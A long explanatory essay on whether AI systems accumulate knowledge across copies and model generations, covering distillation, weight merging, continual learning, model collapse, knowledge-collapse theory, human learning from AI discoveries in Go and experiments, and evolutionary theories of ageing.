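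The text also limits how much new information the copies can share. Suppose each copy processes a million words between exchanges, which is six million bits at Hinton's rate, and then sends out 16 trillion bits of weight changes. The copy calculated those changes from the text and from weights that every other copy already had, so they can't contain more new information than the text did. Each copy therefore sends more than two million bits for every bit of new text.

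The copies could send much less data by sending one another the text, but each copy would then have to process all the others' text as well as its own, and the time saved by dividing up the work would be lost. Pooling is valuable because it transmits the results of study. People can already send each other a whole library in minutes, but the recipient still has to read it. Hinton's comparison with speech exaggerates how much more information machines share, but he is right that a person can't pass on the effects of having studied something.

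### Distillation

Machines that can't share weights can still learn from each other's outputs. In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton describes this as the way to get knowledge out of an ageing analog computer, by training a younger one to mimic it. He calls it "a slow and painful process" and compares it to how people teach one another.

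A digital teacher can pass on more than the right answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. In Hinton's example, there are 32,000 possible tokens. Naming one of them takes about 15 bits, while passing on all the probabilities takes 512,000 bits if each is a 16-bit number.

The small probabilities a network gives to wrong answers can be useful too. Hinton points out that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot. A network that recognises pictures might give a photograph of a BMW a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a garbage truck and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a carrot. A student network that learns to reproduce these numbers also learns something about which objects resemble each other. Human teachers do this less precisely. A radiologist who tells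 a trainee that a shadow is probably pneumonia, possibly a blood clot and certainly not a tumour is also teaching the trainee which conditions can look alike on a scan.

Distillation works between networks of different designs, so a small model can learn from a large one. The student trains on a limited set of examples and may respond differently from the teacher to anything outside that set. It may also be too small to reproduce everything the teacher does. Unlike copying a file, which loses nothing, distillation can cause something like the copying loss in Henrich's model. A long chain of students, each distilled from the last, could lose a difficult skill unless further training made up for it.

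### What happens when copies drift apart?

Copies can pool what they learn by simple averaging only if they have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of neurons and connections, so that each weight in one copy has a counterpart in every other. They should also start from the same weights and exchange changes often. Someone has to decide when they do this and make sure every copy receives the result. The OhmyNews writer notes that an AI system doesn't by itself store new weights and distribute them to its other copies. The writer's larger objection is that released models don't learn from their users.

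The same piece disputes Hinton's claim that copies on different hardware do "exactly" the same thing. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can matter. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and 100 again when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Large models perform many additions in parallel, and the order can vary between machines, so two copies with identical weights may give slightly different outputs. The correction is fair, but these differences do little harm to pooling, because each exchange can give all the copies the same weights again.

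Frequent exchange requires moving a lot of data. If 10,000 copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights each send a full set of changes to a central computer, they send 1.6 × 10¹⁷ bits in one round. Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each copy learn for longer between exchanges, but the copies' weights then become more different, and a model made by averaging them is less likely to work.

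A network with two neurons shows how badly averaging weights can go wrong. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. In network A, the weights are 1 and −1. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3, so the network has learned to remove the minus sign from a number. Network B does the same job with the neurons in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. Both networks are always right, but averaging them gives a network with weights 0 and 0, which outputs zero for every input.

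Swapping the two neurons in network B before averaging would solve the problem. Large networks trained separately are harder to line up, because a neuron in one may have no close match in the other. Copies that start from the same trained weights and change only a little are much more likely to average well, because their neurons still have roughly the same functions.

Engineers use this in model merging, which combines models after separate training. Suppose they train one copy of a model on law and another on chemistry, and one weight rises from 1.0 to 1.3 in the law model but stays at 1.0 in the chemistry model. Averaging gives 1.15, which halves the change from the legal training. The engineers can instead add both models' changes to the original weight, which gives 1.0 + 0.3 + 0, or 1.3. This preserves the results of both trainings when they depend on different weights. When both models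 have changed the same weight, the sum may overshoot or the changes may cancel out, so the engineers have to test the merged model on both law and chemistry.

If merging the weights of a legal model and a chemistry model doesn't work, developers can distil both into a new model, with some loss of knowledge. They can also train a single model on the legal and chemical data together, which avoids the conflict between two sets of weights but repeats much of the training.

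## Do today's AI systems accumulate knowledge over time?

A released AI model learns almost nothing lasting from its users, because developers normally stop changing its weights before release. Knowledge builds up from one model generation to the next, but the developers' employees do much of the work of passing it on. The argument's third premise, that machines escape the slowdown of generational turnover, is therefore only partly true of the systems of 2025 and 2026.

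### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort scan reports, and one copy works out that a certain scanner writes dates with the month before the day. At first the lesson exists only in that copy's context, which is the text it is working on, including the user's instructions, the reports and its own replies. A model can use anything in its context without changing its weights.

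To keep the lesson for longer, engineers can let the copy write notes to an external memory, such as a file or database, and load the relevant ones into the context of later sessions. They can also train the model further, which changes its weights. Or the developer can pass the lesson to a successor by adding corrected reports to its training data or writing a program that converts the dates.

| Place | What disappears | When |
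|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything that nobody has saved elsewhere | When the session ends or the text outgrows the model's limit |
| External memory | Notes that someone deletes or that a search fails to find | At any time |
| Weights | Earlier knowledge that new training overwrites | During further training |
| Data and code for a successor | Whatever the developer leaves out or the successor fails to learn | When the developer builds the next model |

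People can easily read, correct or delete a note about the scanner. According to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), knowledge stored in a model's weights needs no lookup and may generalise beyond the case that produced it. The model might, for example, start checking the date format of other scanners too. But engineers struggle to tell which weights hold the lesson, which makes it hard to trace or remove. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), adds that an edit to the weights leaves no record of the fact it overwrote. It cites a 2025 benchmark of long-running use in which external memory outperformed weight updates.

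External memory suits facts better than skills. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that it does not improve the model's own abilities, much as reading a surgical textbook does not enable someone to operate. The model also has to reread its notes in every session. This is a kind of relearning, but it usually takes seconds, whereas a trainee surgeon needs years.

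### Why developers leave the weights alone

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. This can happen even in a network with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose the network predicts that a parcel will take *a* days to arrive, plus *b* if it is express. Express parcels actually take two days and ordinary ones three.

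Engineers first train the network on express parcels alone, which sets *a* and *b* to 1 and correctly predicts two days. Then they train it on ordinary parcels alone. Only *a* affects these predictions, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network is now right about ordinary parcels but predicts four days for an express one. Training on a mixture of parcels would find *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which are right for both, so the error comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

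One remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, mentions a well-known method of this kind, Elastic Weight Consolidation. In the parcel example, a penalty might stop *a* at 2. The network would then predict two days for an ordinary parcel and three for an express one, both wrong by a day, because the penalty that protects old knowledge also makes new knowledge harder to learn. Training on old and new data together avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep the old data and pay to process it again.

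Developers have other reasons to keep a released model fixed. If its weights changed every day, last month's safety tests would have been run on a different model. *RADE* recommends updating weights infrequently and checking each time whether old abilities still work. Privacy is another reason, because attackers can sometimes extract text that a model memorised in training. A model that learned from the hospital's reports might reveal a patient's details to another customer.

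### Learning after release

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning as competence that increases over time, even if the model stays fixed and only the information around it improves. By that definition, the hospital's model learns continually if its notes keep getting better. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes much recent research as moving towards storing knowledge outside the weights, where people can inspect and revise it. Progress with the weights has been harder. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) calls lifelong memory without full retraining "one of the central open problems" for large models.

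In October 2026, Google Research published one of the more ambitious attempts to make a model accumulate knowledge over time. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method alternates between two phases, which the researchers call wake and sleep. During wake, the model takes in new information and holds it in short-term memory components. During sleep, it takes no input, and the method moves the information into previously dormant parameters, so new facts need not overwrite old ones. The model then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, and trains on those that pass a filter.

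In one test, the model learned to translate into a series of languages that were new to it. Ordinary further training made models forget the earlier languages, but the sleep method kept performance almost unchanged. However, the architecture is fixed and presumably has a limited number of dormant parameters, so the test does not show how long such a model could keep learning.

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied the narrower problem of how to add news to an existing model. They invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, with elections, typhoons and football results, so that no model could have seen the answers. Their method, Synapse, uses a second language model to write articles and questions about these events, then trains the first model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79 percent of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54 percent with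 another method. The updated models sometimes did worse on exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching a database worked better for these. The researchers have not yet tried Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

In one unreplicated experiment from November 2026, a model also changed its own weights without any training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how researchers from six American universities gave a model with 27 billion weights some graded maths answers and let it test edits to itself. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 problems it had not seen. But every session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

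In another experiment that The Rio Times describes, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, raised a small model's score on 500 maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by editing 0.016 percent of that model's weights. If larger models could do this reliably for one another, they could pass on some knowledge without the long imitation that distillation requires. So far the edited models have been thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra probably acquired the ability only by training on records of similar experiments that people had done.

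### Do copies teach one another while people use them?

Another objection in the March 2026 OhmyNews piece is that Hinton's talk of instant sharing will lead the public to think that chatbots in different data centres constantly learn from their users and update one another. Large language models in public use do not work this way. A chatbot seems to learn during a conversation because software stores the earlier messages and adds them to the model's input, but the model's weights stay the same.

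The writer is right about the products and about how many users misunderstand them. Useful live learning would also require someone to filter out jokes, errors and malicious messages before they changed the weights. But the writer's stronger claim, that live learning by every copy is close to impossible even in principle, rests on estimates the writer got from a chatbot. Hinton's description also fits training much better than it fits public use. The writer concedes that the criticism may be exaggerated and that specialists would probably understand what Hinton meant.

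Copies can also share knowledge quickly without changing any weights. If ten thousand copies of the hospital's model read the same notes file, they can all use the lesson about the scanner as soon as one writes it down. A mistaken note would spread just as quickly. *Cortex* (2026), which proposes a way to move the benefit of a context into the weights, suggests that developers could later turn such local lessons into general knowledge for a shared model. That would bring released models closer to Hinton's picture, though with a delay while the developer chose what to include.

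### Retired models and their successors

Released models mostly stay as they are, so a developer has to release a new version to give its customers a more knowledgeable one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaces them often. The retired models in its *Model deprecations* that have dates in their names lasted between about 12 and 25 months from those dates. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025, on 30 November 2026. Software that still sends requests to a retired model gets an error message. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

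Developers seldom publish exactly how they train new models, but outsiders generally assume that they train major ones largely from scratch. A network that starts from random weights has to learn the grammar and arithmetic that its predecessor had already learned. If that assumption is right, AI models have generational turnover, as humans do, but far more often.

Some knowledge can be lost when a new model replaces an old one. *RADE* notes that successive releases may behave differently even when their overall abilities improve, so a new model can be better on average but worse at a particular customer's task. Anthropic advises customers to test their software thoroughly with the replacement before the old model's retirement date.

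A retired model's knowledge can still survive in full. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, so retired models elsewhere may be less likely to survive. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, though it has not promised to do this for every model.

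### What reaches the next model

Even when a successor starts from random weights, its developer can reuse the old training data and add examples that an older model wrote, as the Synapse researchers did, though too much model-written data can make later models worse. The developer can also distil the older model into the new one. Code carries knowledge as well, because a program that makes training faster, whoever wrote it, can help with every later model.

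AI systems now write much of this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

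Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, expressed doubts about such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic report. The review refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

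Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Because the goal is fixed, the result depends less on people's impressions. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training.

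Anthropic also gave Claude agents (copies that can plan and carry out tasks on their own) the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which limits what it can add to the next generation of models.

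Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its figures are good evidence that AI systems now contribute to their successors, but much weaker evidence of how much faster knowledge grows as a result. The company chose what to measure and publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

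### Can AI agents build a ratchet?

Experiments with small AI systems can test accumulation more directly, because researchers control what each generation receives. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They set a demanding test for accumulation, in which the last of several generations of agents had to outperform a single agent that had learned for as long as all the generations combined.

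The agents had three tasks. In the first, they had to learn a sequence of digits, gaining a point for every correct guess and losing one for every mistake. In the second, they had to find goals in the right order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they had to find a short route through cities whose positions were partly or wholly hidden.

Each new agent could at first watch the best agent of the previous generation, but saw it less and less often until it had to act alone. It got no reward for imitating. In one version, the weights stayed fixed and only the agent's short-term memory changed. In the other, every generation trained from random weights, as the successors of large models often seem to do.

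Successive generations of agents usually outperformed a single long-lived agent. In the version of the digit task where each generation started with new weights, agents that had been through one round of accumulation did better than a single agent trained for five times as long as one generation. Cook and colleagues think the single agent settled too early on what it had learned first. Erasing part of its network during training helped it, and combining this with generations worked better still, so starting again was partly an advantage for these agents. The evidence is weaker for the version of the route task where only short-term memory changed. The long-lived agent made no meaningful progress there, so the generations could only be compared with agents trained on shorter episodes.

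In the short-term memory version, Cook and colleagues first trained the agents alongside an artificial expert designed to make mistakes. The agents relied on copying and explored too little if the expert was too accurate, but learned little about how to learn from others if it was too unreliable. Agents also need to recognise which predecessor is worth watching, but in the main experiments the researchers made that choice for them.

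Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried something similar with language models. The system, POLIS, consists of four different models with one to four billion weights each. They solve maths problems separately, and a solution is kept only if every other model judges it correct. The models then rank the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 approved solutions have accumulated, each model trains on them, so the group's discoveries become part of its own weights.

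The models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points on three sets of maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They finished 2.9 to 6.5 points ahead of the best tested method for improving a model in isolation. Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time. The starting score in the table is the mean of the four models' averages before they worked together.

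| Version | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Models before working together | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without weight updates | 45.5 |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Without checking, the models ended up worse than they began, presumably because they trained on one another's mistakes. Checking therefore plays the same role in POLIS as recognising the most skilled person does in Henrich's model. The weight updates mattered more than the shared memory, which supports the view that notes alone are a poor substitute for learned skill.

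POLIS does accumulate knowledge, but on a small scale. Zhuang chose mathematics because its clear right answers let the models check one another without human help. In medicine, by contrast, four models could agree on the wrong treatment for a patient, and their approval would preserve the error. Zhuang also warns that checking takes more work as the group grows, and that training on the same approved solutions may make the models more alike, leaving them with fewer new ideas to select from.

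## Do machines still depend on human knowledge, and what do they do to it?

AI systems still get most of their knowledge from people, and people who use them may learn more or less. Shim discusses both effects in *Immortal AI, Mortal Life* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, April 2026). She starts from the generational "resetting" of human understanding. In the abstract of her preprint, she writes that AI, by contrast, "can persist through evolutionary timescales".

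Shim worries that AI will narrow research and education. Her main example is antibiotics. Bacteria quickly evolve resistance to small-molecule drugs, yet most antibiotic research goes into screening or designing more of them, partly because of excitement about AI. She thinks this draws money and attention away from riskier work on entirely new ways to fight resistance. She also warns of knowledge monocultures, in which researchers who rely on the same tools come to think alike. Despite the article's title, she makes no prediction about extinction or human dominance.

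Shim wants teachers to spend less time on content that AI already handles well and more on thinking originally, identifying the core of a problem and dealing with other people. She also wants societies to preserve ways of learning and doing research outside AI systems, so that knowledge keeps coming from more than one kind of source. She doesn't recommend banning AI from classrooms, which she thinks would fail. Her article is an opinion piece without data of its own.

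### What happens when models learn from models?

Shim notes that data limits AI, and that much of its training data comes from human activity. When a new disease appears, somebody has to examine patients and write reports before a language model can learn about it from text. Developers can train a model on text that an earlier model generated, but this can cause model collapse, in which successive models lose some of the information that the first one learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

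Rare cases are especially easy to lose. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scan reports, two of which describe a rare disease. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new reports, each with a 0.2 percent chance of mentioning the disease. By chance, the new set might contain four such reports, or one, or none. The probability of none is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new reports has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither does any later model trained the same way.

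If the disease survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The probability that it has vanished rises to about 54 percent after five rounds and 71 percent after ten. Sampling alone causes this loss, even though none of the models has a bias against rare diseases. The loss is permanent because once the disease's count reaches zero, it stays there. Setting a model to favour its most likely outputs would speed up the loss.

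Fresh human data can reverse this loss. If people write half of the 1,000 reports in every round, a disease that has vanished has about a 63 percent chance of reappearing in the next set. Keeping the original reports in the training data also works, because they include the two rare cases. Rarer cases require more human data. If a disease occurs once in 100,000 reports, 500 new reports have only about a 0.5 percent chance of including it.

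Later research supports using model-written text as a supplement to human writing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which such text, often rephrased human writing, mainly made training more efficient. Training entirely on model-written text could make models worse. Model collapse is therefore avoidable, but in most fields this requires a continuing supply of human knowledge, or at least good records of what people knew before.

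### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is different because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and 990 are wrong, the proof assistant can reject those, and the next model can train on the remaining ten, which may include something no person has proved before.

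Acemoglu and colleagues give other examples of this kind of discovery. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and a computer search found faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). New human data matter much less in such fields, although people still supplied the rules of Go and chose matrix multiplication as a problem worth solving.

Machines that can check their answers still depend on human knowledge in some ways. A proof assistant can reject a false proof, but it can't restore a type of problem that has dropped out of the training data. Most practical knowledge has no equivalent of a proof assistant. For example, doctors have to give a treatment to patients and wait to find out whether it works.

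### When good advice reduces learning

People may supply less new knowledge if they can get answers from a machine. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, because people turned to AI for the same help. They report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Both sites are public, so an answer written for one person can help thousands of others.

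Their model shows how this could lead to a collapse of shared human knowledge. In each period, a new group of people makes decisions that require both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for instance, needs to know how a disease works and how it affects the patient in front of her. She chooses how hard to study, and her reward comes from understanding her own patient better. Studying also produces a little general knowledge that she passes on as a "public signal", perhaps a published case report. Because one doctor's contribution is tiny, nobody studies harder to improve the public signal.

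The next group inherits the pooled signals. The precision of its general knowledge, X, is one divided by the variance of its estimate, so a larger X means less uncertainty. Studying adds an amount *a* to X. Meanwhile the world changes, as when a new strain of the disease appears, which adds Σ² to the variance:

**next X = 1 / (1/(X + a) + Σ²)**

Suppose the precision of knowledge, X, is 5, studying adds 5, and change in the world adds a variance, Σ², of 0.1. Studying raises precision to 10, which is a variance of 0.1. Change in the world then raises the variance to 0.2, so precision returns to 5 and knowledge is stable.

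Now an AI system starts giving each doctor good recommendations about her own patients, so she can study less and still make decisions at least as good as before. If studying now adds only 2.5, X falls to about 4.3 in the next period, and it would settle at about 3.9 if studying kept adding 2.5. But in the model, facts about a patient are less useful to a doctor who understands the disease less well, so as X falls, doctors gain less from studying and study even less.

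Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on whether a 1 percent fall in the reward for studying reduces study by more or less than 4 percent. When X is very small, halving it cuts the study needed to maintain it to about a quarter, and the reward to about 71 percent, of what they were. If a 1 percent fall in reward reduces study by 2 percent, people then study half as much, which is more than enough to maintain X. If it reduces study by 6 percent, they study an eighth as much, which is too little, and general knowledge disappears.

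Above that line, if the AI's recommendations are less accurate than a certain threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough and loses all of it otherwise. If the recommendations are more accurate than the threshold, general knowledge collapses however much the society starts with. Below the line, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate recommendations still reduce general knowledge.

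People in the model are therefore best off with moderately accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that when knowledge is in danger of collapse, a regulator could withhold the AI's recommendations until knowledge recovers, then limit their accuracy. Sharing knowledge more widely also helps, though the threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share it.

### What the model leaves out

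These results depend on strong assumptions. In the basic model, AI gives advice about individual cases and contributes no general knowledge, which excludes a system that discovers how a disease works or teaches doctors about it. The model also assumes that knowledge about a particular patient is worthless without general knowledge, so even perfectly accurate advice is useless once general knowledge has collapsed. A real patient might recover by following advice that nobody understood.

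Nobody in the model is paid to produce general knowledge, whereas real societies employ scientists, reward inventors with patents and require doctors to study for years. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that professional standards can stop study from falling too far. A response above 4 percent is also large, since a 10 percent fall in reward would then reduce study by more than a third. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate this response for any real occupation.

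The paper also considers two factors it had excluded. If AI also helps people pool general knowledge, very accurate AI still destroys that knowledge unless pooling improves fast enough. If machines produce some general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, but it can settle at a low level, and more accurate AI advice still reduces it.

The model may be too favourable to machines because its AI stays equally accurate however little people know, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI systems need human knowledge as an input. If accuracy fell as human knowledge declined, people would have a reason to start studying again, which could stop the collapse. But they might have little knowledge and poor advice until they caught up.

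### Can people keep what machines discover?

A machine could increase human knowledge if people learned its discoveries and taught them to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 1,155 people, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. Participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. Taking the best immediate reward every time could earn up to 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach seven gains of 400 each, for a total of 2,650.

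Participants belonged to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. In about five minutes, the machines practised on 1,000 networks and the people in the first generation practised on six. Each participant in a later generation saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The participant watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried alone. Every network was new to the participant, so memorising a route did not help.

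| Result | 15 populations with only people | 15 populations that began with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy present in every later generation | 0 | 9 |
| Best strategy present for a time | 1 | 6 |
| Best strategy never found | 14 | 0 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, 90 percent of the first learners chose a machine to copy. In each later generation, about 30 to 50 percent of participants could describe the strategy in writing, so many of them had understood it.

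But the advantage shrank over the generations. People who learned directly from the machines scored about 405 points more per network than people in the human-only populations. Three generations later, the difference was about 229 points. Henrich's model would predict this decline for a small group of imperfect copiers, and an experiment with five generations can't show where it would stop. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), the preprint, includes a simulation in which the machines had no lasting effect if learners chose at random whom to copy.

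Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the difficulty of the task carefully, after pilot studies in which people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that required long, exact sequences. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm improved people's performance only temporarily, and they copied its solutions less often than equally good human ones. The later result shows that people can keep a machine's discovery when it is hard to find, easy to learn and obviously successful, but it provides little evidence of how many discoveries meet those conditions.

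Thomas Eisenmann, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that people can develop new skills instead of becoming more dependent if they can understand what machines discover. Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model can't produce this outcome because its AI never discovers anything general. The experiment didn't let people have the machine play for them, so it doesn't test whether easy answers reduce learning.

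### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players could soon train with programs stronger than any person. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's preferred move.

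The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also departed from all previously recorded sequences earlier in the game, and the first move to do so in each game counts as novel. Novel moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points of winning chance and other moves by about 0.6. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, but the gap then shrank to about 0.1.

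Players could have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memorising wouldn't help. Play also improved among the 60 percent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choice. It improved between moves 21 and 50 too, even though about 99 percent of games had reached a previously unrecorded sequence by move 21. Memory can't easily explain all of this. However, the study used KataGo to rate the moves, so players who had absorbed the programs' style might score somewhat better for that reason alone. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI.

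Other evidence supports Shim's worry about monocultures. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied eight-move opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, and concluded that AI had advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can combine a few popular patterns into new sequences. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans now find openings repetitive. It also reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37 percent of the time. This alone is weak evidence of imitation, because about 40 percent of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's.

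### The gap between human and machine knowledge

Go players learned a great deal from the programs without catching up with them. In other fields, people may benefit from a machine's knowledge without acquiring it. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Biologists use its predictions, but so far these haven't given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. Such knowledge widens the gap between what machines know and what people know, even if everyone benefits from it. The gap is likely to grow fastest in fields such as mathematics, where machines can check their own work and people may struggle to learn all the results.

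In fields that depend on human observation, machines can increase their lead over people without learning anything. If radiologists study less because a model reads scans well, they will fall further behind it even if the model doesn't improve. They will also write fewer expert reports on new diseases, so the next model will have less to learn from. Radiologists and machines could then both be worse at recognising a new disease, even though the machines' lead had grown.

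## Does the turnover of generations hold humans back or help them?

Generational turnover means people spend years relearning what others already knew, but it can also free a field or a society from leaders whom nobody dares to challenge. The argument's second premise covers only the relearning. The best evidence of a benefit comes from science, where outsiders bring new ideas into a field after its leading figure dies. Machines might get the same benefit without the relearning, since a developer can replace a model and keep its weights. But this happens only if whoever controls the model wants to replace it.

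### Did ageing evolve to make room for the young?

In the nineteenth century the biologist August Weismann suggested that death evolved because it removes worn-out individuals and makes room for the next generation. If so, turnover is an adaptation, and a population without it might suffer. Weismann later abandoned the idea, as *Directional selection coupled with kin selection favors the establishment of senescence* (2023) recounts. The biologist Peter Medawar pointed out that the theory was circular, because it tried to explain aging by assuming that older individuals were already worn out.

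Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, add that Weismann's idea depends on selection between groups, which is normally much weaker than selection between individuals. An animal that outlived its neighbours would usually leave more offspring, so its long-lived descendants would spread through the group even if the group did worse.

Medawar's own explanation starts from the fact that most animals risk dying young. Suppose accidents and predators kill 10 percent of a population every year, whatever the animals' age. About 35 percent are still alive after ten years and only 4 percent after thirty. A gene that kills its carriers at the age of one will soon disappear, but a gene that kills them at thirty harms very few, and those few have already had most of their offspring, so natural selection hardly acts on it.

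Such genes can build up over time. If a dominant harmful mutation arises at a rate μ and reduces its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s, its frequency settles at about μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000, a gene that reduces reproductive success by 10 percent stays at a frequency of about 1 in 10,000. If it acts so late in life that the reduction is only 0.01 percent, its frequency can reach about 1 in 10.

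The biologist George Williams added that selection can actively spread a gene that helps early in life and does harm later. Kowald and Kirkwood give high testosterone as a possible example, because it is good for reproduction but might increase the risk of prostate cancer in old age. Kirkwood's own theory is that an animal can use its energy to repair its body or to grow and reproduce, and that the best division always leaves some damage unrepaired.

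In all three theories, ageing is a by-product and turnover has no function. An animal that could stop ageing without any drawback would be better off, so these theories give no reason to think that machines lose anything by not ageing.

### When a shorter life wins

*Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015) challenged this view with a simulation. In it, each square of a grid is empty, holds a resource such as grass, or holds a resource and a consumer such as a grazing animal. Grass spreads into empty neighbouring squares, and consumers reproduce into neighbouring squares that have grass. A consumer may use up the grass on its square and leave it bare, or die from a built-in cause and leave the grass behind. Offspring inherit their parent's built-in death rate, with occasional small changes.

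Built-in death evolved at every setting of grass growth and consumption that Werfel and colleagues tried in this basic version. Longer-lived mutants often did better at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations, but they stripped their surroundings of grass, and their descendants lost out to shorter-lived rivals that had more of it. When a single consumer capable of evolving built-in death entered a population without it, its descendants took over in about 1 to 2.5 percent of trials. In several million attempts, consumers without built-in death never took over a population that had it.

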